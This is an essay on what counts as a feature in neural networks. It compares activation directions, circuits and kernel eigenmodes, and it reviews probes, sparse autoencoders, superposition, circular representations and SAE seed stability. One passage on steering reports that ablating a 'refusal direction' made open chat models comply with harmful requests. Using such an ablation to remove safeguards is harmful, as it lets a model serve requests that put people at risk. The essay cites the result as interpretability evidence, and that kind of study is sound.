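# Directions, circuits and kernel eigenmodes as candidate features of neural networks

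## What the definition of a feature asks for

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. Most explanations use *features*, which are quantities inside the network that each track something about the input, such as the language of a sentence or the presence of a wheel in a photograph, and that together account for the output. Researchers disagree about what kind of object a feature is. Some look for directions in the space of a network's internal values, some for circuits of connected components, and some for the eigenmodes of kernels, which are functions that measure how similarly the network treats two inputs. Researchers use different tools to find each kind of unit, and a tool can introduce structure that isn't in the network, so much of the disagreement is about which units belong to the network and which are products of the method.

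### The quantities inside a network

A neural network turns an input (a list of numbers that encodes an image or a text) into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input, and the activations of a layer form a vector. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones.

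Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a theoretical study of how small networks acquire features, write a two-layer network in roughly this form:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + …

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, and σ is the fixed function. The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

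A network with two units is enough to illustrate the other quantities. Let w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, and let σ be ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When both numbers in the input are positive, the network subtracts the second from the first. On input A = (2, 1), the activations are (2, 1) and the output is 1. On input B = (1, 2), the activations are (1, 2) and the output is −1.

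A direction is a vector in the space of activations, and its value on an input is its inner product with the activations there. The direction (1, −1) has the value 1 on A and −1 on B. The covariance matrix of the activations describes how they vary together over a set of inputs. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Over A and B, the covariance matrix has eigenvectors (1, −1) with eigenvalue 0.5 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 0, so all the variation lies along (1, −1). Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by their eigenvalues.

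The gradient of the output lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. This network has six weights, four going into the units and two coming out. Its gradient is (2, 1, −2, −1, 2, 1) on A and (1, 2, −1, −2, 1, 2) on B. These two gradients are the rows of the Jacobian. Their inner product is 12, and each has an inner product of 15 with itself. These inner products are values of the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK). A small change of weights along A's gradient therefore raises the output on B by 12/15 as much as it raises the output on A.

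The kernel's values on A and B form a two-by-two matrix with 15 on the diagonal and 12 off it. One eigenvector, (1, 1), has eigenvalue 27 and gives both inputs the same value. The other, (1, −1), has eigenvalue 3 and gives them opposite values. The outputs, 1 and −1, lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue. So even in this example, a large eigenvalue does not mean that an eigenvector contributes to the output.

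### A property of the data, or a part of the model

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, set out a research agenda that borrows from renormalisation, the methods physicists use to describe one system at different resolutions. They note that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a property of the data that a model can learn and for the model component that represents that property.

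The distinction matters because either can exist without the other. Kunin and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 20. The network receives two numbers, each encoded as a shifted copy of the same template of 20 values, and has to return the template shifted by their sum. The template is a mixture of three cosine waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. All three waves are in the data from the start, but the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. For part of training, the weakest wave is therefore a feature of the data that no component of the network represents.

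In toy experiments, interpretability researchers often begin with known properties of the data and study how a network stores them. When they study large models, they begin with the components and have to guess at the properties. Greenspan and colleagues point out that an internal direction is not guaranteed to correspond to a true feature of the data, because the correspondence depends on the training regime and on which solutions the network tends to favour.

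### The clauses of the definition

Greenspan and colleagues deliberately define a feature loosely, as any "model-natural" component that captures meaningful structure in data and representations. By this they mean "a derived variable computed from model internals" that one can track under coarse-graining and relate to observables. The variable may be a function of one input or of a pair. They avoid assuming that features are directions, because that assumption probably misses nonlinear, hierarchical or context-dependent structure.

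In the clause *computed from model internals*, the internals are inputs, weights, activations and gradients. Including inputs is odd, because the average brightness of a photograph then passes the clause even if the network makes no use of brightness. The clause still excludes facts that none of these numbers determine, such as who took the photograph. A property of the data therefore becomes a candidate only once someone specifies how to compute it from the internals.

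*Tracked under coarse-graining.* Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables, while keeping chosen measurements nearly unchanged. A variable is tracked if we can say whether it survives, merges with others or drops out. The paper's example comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that rebuild activations from a learned dictionary of directions. With a larger dictionary, a "scientist" feature splits into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Going from the larger dictionary to the smaller one merges these three variables into one.

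The clause does not require a feature to survive coarse-graining. According to the paper, a feature can be relevant at one scale and irrelevant at another, and an irrelevant feature is still a feature. A variable can fail the clause only after someone specifies a coarse-graining scheme, and the paper leaves the choice of scheme open.

The definition requires a feature to be *related to observables*, which are measurable quantities that a description has to preserve. The paper's glossary lists the loss, benchmark performance, probe scores, statistics of internal activations and responses to interventions. This list is so broad that the requirement excludes little. If statistics of activations count as observables, any direction along which activations vary is related to one, the variance along that direction. The requirement is restrictive only when the analyst chooses the observable beforehand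 and from outside the layer under study, such as the probability of a particular answer.

The definition allows a feature to be a function of one input or of two. The paper gives activations and circuits as examples of the first and kernel eigenmodes as the example of the second, but these examples are a little loose. Its glossary defines a circuit as a set of components and connections, which is not a function until someone runs it on an input and reads off a result. The kernel takes two inputs, but an eigenmode of the kernel gives each input one number, as (1, −1) did for A and B above. These problems don't undermine the definition, but they obscure a difference between directions and eigenmodes. A direction's value on an input can be computed once the activations are known, whereas an eigenmode depends on the whole set of inputs used to compute the kernel.

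### What "model-natural" adds

The remaining part of the definition is its opening adjective, "model-natural". Greenspan and colleagues use it for structures into which a network organises information during training and inference, and which reflect the network's architecture, data and training details. Structure that comes from the analyst's tool is not model-natural.

They sharpen the contrast by distinguishing two kinds of cutoff, where a cutoff is the point on a scale beyond which one drops finer variables. *Implicit* cutoffs arise in training, because a network has finite resources and resolves the structure of its data only up to some level of detail. *Explicit* cutoffs come from the tool. Examples are the share of variance at which a PCA stops, the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and the number of clusters. In their view, a good explicit cutoff may be coarser than the implicit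 one if a coarser description is enough, but it should not resolve details finer than those the network has learned.

The modular-addition network has an implicit cutoff that one can calculate. According to Kunin and colleagues' formula, the loss in their example starts at about 6.56, falls to 1.56 once the network has learned the strongest wave, to 0.31 after the next one, and to zero after the third. If training stops on the plateau at 0.31, the network has learned only two waves. A tool that reports one of them gives a coarse but accurate description, while a tool that reports three includes a wave that the network does not compute.

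Nobody has such a formula for a large model. The signs that Greenspan and colleagues mention are gaps in the eigenvalues of kernels and directions in which the activations hardly vary. They conjecture that the structure a network resolves forms a hierarchy of features, and they say that these signs probably reflect only part of any hierarchy in the data. A gap can also mislead, as the two-unit network showed. A cut between its eigenvalues of 27 and 3 would look reasonable on the spectrum but would discard everything that distinguishes A from B.

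### Four test cases

"Model-natural" and "derived variable" mean different things, although the "i.e." in the definition suggests that they are equivalent. Four candidates that nobody would consider discoveries show the difference.

| Candidate | Computed from internals | Trackable | Bears on an observable | Function of one or two inputs | Model-natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single neuron | yes | yes | usually | yes | depends on the architecture |
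| Random direction | yes | yes | weakly | yes | no |
| Probe on an untrained network | yes | yes | yes, if its own score counts | yes | doubtful |
| The loss | only with the correct answer | no, the scheme holds it fixed | trivially | per example, but not as an average | yes |

**A single neuron** easily meets every condition in the "derived variable" half of the definition. Its activation is a function of the input, pruning neurons is one of the coarse-graining schemes the paper lists, and an analyst can switch a neuron off and measure the loss.

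Whether the neuron is a natural unit is a separate question. Without the ReLU, the two-unit network computes x₁ − x₂ for every input. Its units can be replaced by two others without changing the output. One has the activation (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and an outgoing weight of 0, and the other has the activation (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and an outgoing weight of √2. Switching off the first unit before the replacement changes the output to −x₂, but switching off the first unit after the replacement leaves the output unchanged.

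Kunin and colleagues face the general form of this problem. In a linear network, any invertible matrix can mix the hidden units without changing the function, as long as the outgoing weights undo the mixing. The paper therefore analyzes linear networks in terms of orthogonal basis vectors instead of neurons, and each vector contributes one simple piece of the overall map. In its modular-addition network, the units square their inputs, so the outgoing weights can no longer undo an arbitrary mixing. Each neuron settles on a single frequency, which makes it a very good feature. The neuron is therefore "model-natural" in one architecture but not in the other, and no other clause of the definition distinguishes the two cases.

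**A random direction** is a vector of random numbers, and the analyst treats its inner product with the activations as a variable. In a layer of d units, a random direction of length 1 has on average a squared inner product of 1/d with any fixed direction of length 1. For 1,000 units the typical inner product is about 0.03 in size, so the random direction is slightly related to everything the layer does. It can also be tracked, since a scheme that keeps k of d orthogonal directions keeps on average a fraction k/d of its squared length. It is excluded because a random-number generator chose it, independently of the architecture and the training.

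Compression efficiency, at least, can be measured. In their account of sparse autoencoders, Greenspan and colleagues cite as evidence that the learned directions compress activations more efficiently than either PCA or random bases with matched statistics. Beating a random control is a reasonable minimum for anything claimed to be a feature, but the definition does not include it.

**A probe on an untrained network** is harder to deal with. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some label from a network's activations. If a layer has random weights W, as many units as the input has entries, and no ReLU, then W is almost certainly invertible. If the label depends on the input x through an inner product v·x, then the probe u = (Wᵀ)⁻¹v has the value u·Wx = v·x on every input. The probe therefore predicts the label exactly as well as the raw input does, even though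 the network has not been trained.

The observables clause does not exclude this probe, although an untrained network has no useful behaviour for it to bear on, because the paper's list of observables includes probe scores and this probe scores very well. The remaining requirement is that a feature be "model-natural". That requirement cannot exclude everything in an untrained network, because the paper also counts as features the eigenfunctions of the neural network Gaussian process kernel, which describes the functions that a network is likely to compute before training.

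A better reason to exclude the probe's vector is its source. The eigenfunctions of that kernel follow from the architecture and the inputs, while the probe's vector comes from labels that the analyst supplied. But this objection also applies to probes on trained networks, which get their vectors from labels too. An analyst should at least run the same probe before and after training and credit training only with the difference. Equal scores would still show little, because a network may well use a property that the probe could already read before training.

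**The loss** on one example is a function of one input if the correct answer counts as part of the input. It does for a language model that predicts the next word of a text, but for an image classifier the answer comes from outside. The average loss over a dataset is not a function of one or two inputs, so that clause of the definition excludes it. The clause does not exclude the loss on a single example, which also bears on an observable because it is one. Its role in coarse-graining rules it out. The paper describes a scheme that takes in a set of features, a cutoff, and one or more observables with a tolerance for error, then discards features while holding the observables fixed. The scheme cannot both hold a variable fixed and sort it as relevant or irrelevant. The definition would be tighter if it required a feature to be distinct from the observable it is related to.

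### Meaningful to whom

The body of the paper requires a feature to be "meaningful structure". The glossary at its end instead requires a feature to represent what goes on inside the model in terms that a person can understand. The cases above show that either requirement can be met without the other.

A neuron in the modular-addition network has 20 outgoing weights that trace a cosine. Someone who plots the weights and thinks of Fourier analysis can easily understand the neuron, while someone who reads them as a list of decimals sees only noise. Removing the neuron would do the same damage to the output in both cases. The definition in the body covers the neuron from the moment training produces it, but under the glossary's wording its status depends on the observer and what mathematics they know. Conversely, a probe for "this sentence is in French" on an untrained network represents a concept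 that anyone understands but the network has never learned.

Elsewhere, Greenspan and colleagues name faithfulness to the model and intelligibility to humans as separate goals, and they remark that a statistically pure feature might still correspond to a fuzzy, uninterpretable concept. Their purpose also favours the version of the definition in the body of the paper. They want to bound the influence of everything that a coarse description leaves out. A component that changes the output counts towards that bound even if nobody can interpret it, but a definition that admits only intelligible components would exclude it. Intelligibility is therefore better treated as a desirable property of features than as part of their definition.

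### The two older definitions

Kunin and colleagues compare definitions from two neighbouring fields. In mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks, researchers use "feature", "circuit" and "motif" for components that correspond to concepts or functions a human can interpret. Directions, subnetworks of weights and recurring patterns of activation all qualify. Kunin and colleagues observe that these definitions generally lack a precise mathematical form.

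Deep learning theory defines a network's features precisely, as the entries of the gradient of its output with respect to its parameters. The inner product of these gradients at two inputs x and x′ is the kernel K(x, x′), and feature *learning* means that this kernel changes during training. In the lazy regime, the kernel hardly changes, and the network behaves like a linear model on fixed features, the entries of the Jacobian at the start of training. Kunin and colleagues say that this definition, though precise, offers little interpretability, but they adopt it and apply it to tasks that interpretability researchers like to study.

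The theorists' definition is more permissive than it looks. Under it, the two-unit network has six features, one for each weight. The gradient with respect to an outgoing weight aᵢ is the activation of unit i, so two of these features are the neurons themselves. Any direction in that hidden layer, even a random one, is a weighted sum of those two. An untrained network also has a full set of tangent features. We can use the definition to tell whether features changed during training, but not which of the many combinations of gradients deserve attention.

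The 2026 definition combines gradients and kernels from the theorists with the link to behaviour from interpretability. It relies mostly on the "model-natural" clause to select features, but this is the only clause for which Greenspan and colleagues give no procedure. They say that model-natural scales still have to be discovered and justified, and they describe the search for them as largely empirical.

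## Directions in activation space

The value of a direction v on an input is v·h, where h is a layer's activation vector for that input. Calling a direction a feature means claiming that this number tracks a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in French, and that later layers depend on the number.

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. The model computes its scores for the next token from the vector's final value. An analyst can *read* a direction v in the residual stream h by computing v·h, or *write* along it by adding a multiple of v to h.

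### Five ways to compute a direction

| Method | The direction | Labels | Settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of class means | μ₊ − μ₋, the mean activations on inputs with the property minus the mean on inputs without it | yes | the two sets of inputs, the layer and the token |
| Linear probe | the w that, with an offset b, minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))), where y is 1 for inputs with the property and −1 for the others | yes | the same, plus any penalty on large w |
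| Principal components | the eigenvectors u of the covariance matrix C of the activations, Cu = λu, largest λ first | no | the inputs and the number of components |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | the columns of W_dec after training | no | dictionary size, sparsity, nonlinearity, training data and random seed |
| Averaged gradients | the rows of W_U J | no, the model's vocabulary supplies the names | the prompts to average over |

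The last two rows need some explanation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write an SAE as an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The encoder turns h into a much longer vector z of non-negative coefficients, nearly all of them zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the columns of W_dec, each multiplied by its coefficient. The loss is the reconstruction error plus α times a sparsity penalty. In older versions, σ is ReLU and the penalty is the sum of the coefficients. In a TopK autoencoder, σ keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each coefficient. Every dictionary entry has two vectors, a row of W_enc used to compute its coefficient and a column of W_dec used to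 rebuild the activations. Researchers usually report the column.

The gradient method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to the residual stream h at one layer and token position t changes the final residual stream at t and at every later position t′. The matrix of derivatives ∂h_final,t′/∂h_t describes this effect to first order. (These derivatives are with respect to activations, unlike those in the Jacobian behind the tangent kernel, which are with respect to weights.) J averages these matrices over positions and over a thousand prompts, which removes effects peculiar to a single prompt. The matrix W_U turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The row of W_U J for the token "lightning" is the direction that most efficiently raises the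 score of "lightning", now or later in the text, in an average context.

These methods can disagree even in a layer of two units. Suppose the mean activations are (21, 21) on French sentences and (19, 19) on English ones, with equally many of each. Within each language, the activations vary independently and normally, with variance 1 in the first unit and 9 in the second. The difference of means is (2, 2). With plenty of data, a logistic probe converges to a multiple of (9, 1), because it gives less weight to the noisier second unit. The top principal component is roughly (1, 8), because most of the variance is in the second unit. If the next layer uses only the first unit, the gradient of the output is a multiple of (1, 0). All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and only the gradient depends on what the rest of the network does with the layer.

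### Rotating a layer and undoing the rotation

Without a nonlinearity, we can mix a layer's units and undo the mixing in the next weights, as in the two-unit network without its ReLU. Suppose the mixing is a rotation R, whose transpose undoes it (RᵀR = I). If we replace the activations h with Rh and the next weights W with WRᵀ, the next layer still receives WRᵀRh = Wh. The direction for French moves from v to Rv, but its value on every sentence stays the same, because (Rv)·(Rh) = v·h.

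If some direction in activation space tracks French, some direction will still track it after the space is rotated, but a unit that tracked French, such as unit 7, generally won't. Researchers also can't compare directions in two separately trained networks entry by entry, because one network may be a rotated version of the other.

Rotating a layer's activations before a ReLU and rotating them back afterwards can change what the network computes. For example, a ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate them by 45 degrees, they become (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the changes that do preserve the computation are reordering the units and scaling them, which means multiplying a unit's input by a positive factor s and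 dividing its output by s.

The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, so rotating all of these matrices together affects the network's output only through normalisation. LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, only divides by a measure of length, and it permits any rotation after one folds its learned gains into the next weights. Training can still favour particular coordinates. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts the step for each weight to the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the basis. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tentatively attributed the special behaviour of individual coordinates in the residual stream to Adam.

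Rescaling a ReLU unit can change the result of principal component analysis without changing the function the network computes. In the French and English example, dividing the weights into the second unit by three and multiplying the weights out of it by three leaves the network's outputs unchanged but reduces the variance of the unit's noise to 1. The top principal component, which followed the noise in the original network, now points along (3, 1), the new difference between the class means, and so separates the two languages.

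After the rescaling, the probe's vector changes from (9, 1) to (9, 3) and gives each sentence the same value as before. But the difference of means changes from (2, 2) to (2, 2/3). The second entry triples in one vector and shrinks to a third in the other because vectors that read and vectors that write transform in opposite ways. The cosine between them rises from 0.78 to 1. Angles between probes and steering vectors therefore mean little without a justification for the scale. Park, Choe and Veitch offered one in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They derived a different inner product from the vectors that a language model uses to score words. Under this inner product, concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal, and the reading and writing versions of a concept coincide.

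### Concepts as straight lines

Directions are the natural units of a network if the network represents concepts linearly, each concept needs only one dimension, there is one correct set of directions, and later layers use those directions. The evidence for these four premises varies widely in quality.

Directions are the best supported of the three candidates. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) split the *linear representation hypothesis* into the claim that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line and the claim that a model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. They also list the findings that inspired the hypothesis. Early word vectors contained directions for semantic concepts, and later researchers found directions for the state of an Othello board, the truth of an assertion, a place's latitude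 and a person's birth year.

The second claim has to explain how a model can represent far more concepts than a layer has units, as models seem to do. The proposed solution is *superposition*: h = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …, with many more vectors vᵢ than dimensions, any two of them nearly orthogonal, and few of the values fᵢ different from zero at once. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show why sparsity matters. Any two have an inner product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the inner products of h with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to 0. If the first two features are active together, both with value 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half their true values.

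Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to pass a list of numbers through a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When most of the numbers were nonzero at once, the networks kept only the most important ones and represented each along its own orthogonal direction. When few were nonzero, the networks used more directions than the layer had dimensions, for example five in a plane, arranged as a pentagon. Greenspan and colleagues trace SAEs back to this result.

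The evidence is less direct for large models. Gerasimov and colleagues reconstructed 89% of the variance of a layer's activations in GPT-2 using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions, of which 64 were active per token. A sparse sum of directions therefore approximates these activations well. However, the autoencoder was built to find such an approximation, and the remaining 11% of the variance could have any structure.

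Being intelligible doesn't establish that a direction is a feature of the network either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic interpretation could still give the resulting directions high scores. In this method, a language model describes when a direction is active and then has to predict its activity from the description. Probes on untrained networks raise the same problem, although SAEs don't use labels. The input text already has enough structure to make many directions look meaningful.

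### When one dimension is not enough

A simple nonlinear code stores two symbols, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, in one number, h = x₁ + 0.1x₂. The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second is +1 at h = 1.1 and h = −0.9, and −1 at h = 0.9 and h = −1.1. These values alternate along the line, so no linear reading recovers the second symbol. It can be recovered by subtracting x₁ from h and taking the sign of the remainder.

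Csordás and colleagues (2024) found such "onion" codes in small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks gave each position in the sequence its own order of magnitude instead of its own direction. Only the smallest networks relied on this solution alone, and the larger ones had linear representations. The result refutes the claim that networks always represent things linearly, but it gives little reason to expect onion codes in a large language model.

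Circles are a milder exception, and they occur in large models. Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary directions of SAEs by cosine similarity and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In one GPT-2 group, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and other groups showed the same pattern for months and for the years of the 20th century. These representations are linear in the sense that each lies in a flat plane, but they aren't one-dimensional.

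Engels and colleagues define features in a way that prevents the cosine and sine of a day's angle from counting as two ordinary features. They call a multi-dimensional feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, as might happen with latitude and longitude. A feature is also reducible if it is a mixture of cases that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions, as with breeds of dog that each have their own axis. On a circle, a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. The seven days are a less clear case than a full circle, because a line through two corners of a heptagon contains two sevenths of the data, which makes the days partly a mixture. In practice, Engels and colleagues measure reducibility by degrees. Out of about 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years ranked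 9th, 28th and 15th as candidates for irreducible features.

The researchers then tested whether models use the circles. They gave the models prompts such as what day is two days from Monday, with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right. In Llama and Mistral, the researchers moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer.

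The intervention shows that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model adds two days by rotating two sevenths of the way around the circle. Feucht and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama handles such questions with base-10 addition. Both findings can be true if the model gets the day from its position on the circle and then converts it to a number.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether positions between the days on the weekday circle represent intermediate times. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activations slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.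 Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Clock times also changed the activations, but 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the circle.

They also moved the activations up to halfway towards the next day and asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activations the same distance along the direction that separates late from early, which lies outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own, fairly ordinary direction.

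When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations around the circle at layer 2, the later layers responded in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly in between. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days landed closer to the centre, along the spoke of one of the days, rather than halfway between them. For days two apart, the radius shrank from 0.56 to 0.43 as the odds became even. So each weekday behaves much like an ordinary direction whose value measures confidence, except that the seven directions share a plane. But weekdays are discrete, and the experiment doesn't show whether colour or temperature works the same way. The researchers also concede that nobody fully understands why activations sit in such insensitive regions, so the steps are weaker evidence than the clock-time results.

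Other work gives curved shapes a larger role. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) replace the sum of lines with a sum of *manifolds*, smooth low-dimensional surfaces on which position encodes the value of a concept. If every manifold is a ray, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colours and days, and the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved the activations from the centre of one value to the next. This smoothness may depend on which layer is changed. Gupta and colleagues re-examined a similar result for weekdays and got smooth changes only when they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to turn a smooth change in the activations into an abrupt change in the answer.

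An SAE can reconstruct a manifold without revealing its shape. Its coefficients are non-negative, so two dictionary directions can reach only the wedge between them, and a circle around the origin needs at least three. If the SAE has more directions than it needs, it can assign each one to a stretch of the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues call *tiling*. They tested an SAE with a dictionary of 512 directions on known synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions. When about four directions were active at a time, a compact group of directions spanned each manifold. When fewer were active, the SAE broke the manifolds up and shared directions between unrelated ones. When many more were active, some were redundant at every point. In real models, they found a mixture of these outcomes. A direction for "Tuesday" or "about 20 degrees" may therefore be one tile of a larger shape, with boundaries that come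 from the SAE.

### Whether the set is unique

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness directly by training two SAEs, each with 32,768 dictionary entries, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Because dictionary order is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry with a unique partner in the other SAE to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if matching by reading vectors and matching by writing vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

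By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 entries, they shared 30%. A cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. When nine SAEs were compared on the small model, on average about 35% of the entries in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched entries had clear explanations, so any single run misses directions that a person would call features.

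Earlier results had suggested more consistency across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training was robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose acknowledge previous work that found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. They attribute the higher agreement to smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, and they also found that ReLU SAEs agree more.

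Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the exercise with 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each direction, the probability that it reappears in another run. They matched only the writing vectors, again at a cosine of 0.7. The average probability was about 0.75. They call a direction stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| Type of SAE | Active directions per token | Variance rebuilt | Unstable | Stable |
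| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The SAEs in the last two rows rebuild the activations equally well, but one has three times as many unstable directions as the other, so much of the instability must come from the SAEs themselves. More data doesn't remove it. In the main TopK setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion training tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

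The unstable directions matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing a random set of stable directions damaged the model's predictions far more than removing a set of unstable directions four times as large. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable directions, compared with 11% for stable ones.

The unstable directions also have some structure. Together they occupy a region of lower dimension than the stable ones do, and the region found with one seed describes the unstable directions of other seeds well. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs largely agreed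 on the subspace they lie in. This fits Bhalla and colleagues' account of manifolds, which an SAE can tile in several equally good ways. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the test doesn't prove that every unstable direction in GPT-2 arises this way.

In cases like these, the model determines a subspace and the SAE's seed determines the directions within it. Reproducibility alone can't establish that a feature is model-natural, since PCA gives the same answer every time and still followed the noise in the two-unit example. The comparison with the random GPT-2 is more persuasive, because there the large stable group collapsed. The structure that SAEs with different seeds recover therefore comes partly from training the network, not just from training the SAE.

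### Whether the network uses the direction

A probe can find a property that the rest of the network ignores, so researchers change the activations to test whether the network uses a direction. *Ablation* removes a direction v, scaled to length 1, by replacing the activation h with h − (v·h)v. *Steering* replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did both with a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, which is strong evidence that the direction plays a part in refusals.

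Steering is less reliable for many other behaviours. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the difference-of-means method on Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had shown that steering succeeds on some of these sets and fails on others, and that a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts.

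Each training pair contains one answer with the behaviour and one without, and the difference between their activations is a vector. Braun found that steering is more reliable when these vectors point in similar directions and when the two kinds of answer are well separated along the final steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails where a straight line poorly approximates the way the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but a set of questions that mixes several behaviours under one name would also produce poor separation and vectors that point in different directions, even if each behaviour had a good direction of its own.

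He also computed steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. A first-order approximation helps explain this. To first order, adding v to the activations changes an output by g·v, where g is the gradient of that output. If g = (1, 0), then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect. In a layer of 4,096 units, the vectors with a given first-order effect form a 4,095-dimensional space. Successful steering therefore shows that v has a component the network responds to, but it can't identify v as the feature.

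Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a concept lies on a curved surface, pushing activations along one SAE direction moves them off the surface, into a region that ordinary text never produces. The resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of what the direction normally does. Ablation has a similar weakness, since zero may be as unusual for the model as a very large value.

### Sparse autoencoders and their rivals in 2026

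Researchers still use SAEs widely, but they make weaker claims about them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than as the list of features a model truly uses. Newer designs such as Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, are meant to make the learned features depend less on the dictionary size the analyst chooses.

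To reduce seed dependence, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the directions from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The new dictionary was much more stable and reconstructed the activations nearly as well as a standard one. The method requires several training runs instead of one. It also selects for agreement between SAEs, which would preserve any bias they all share.

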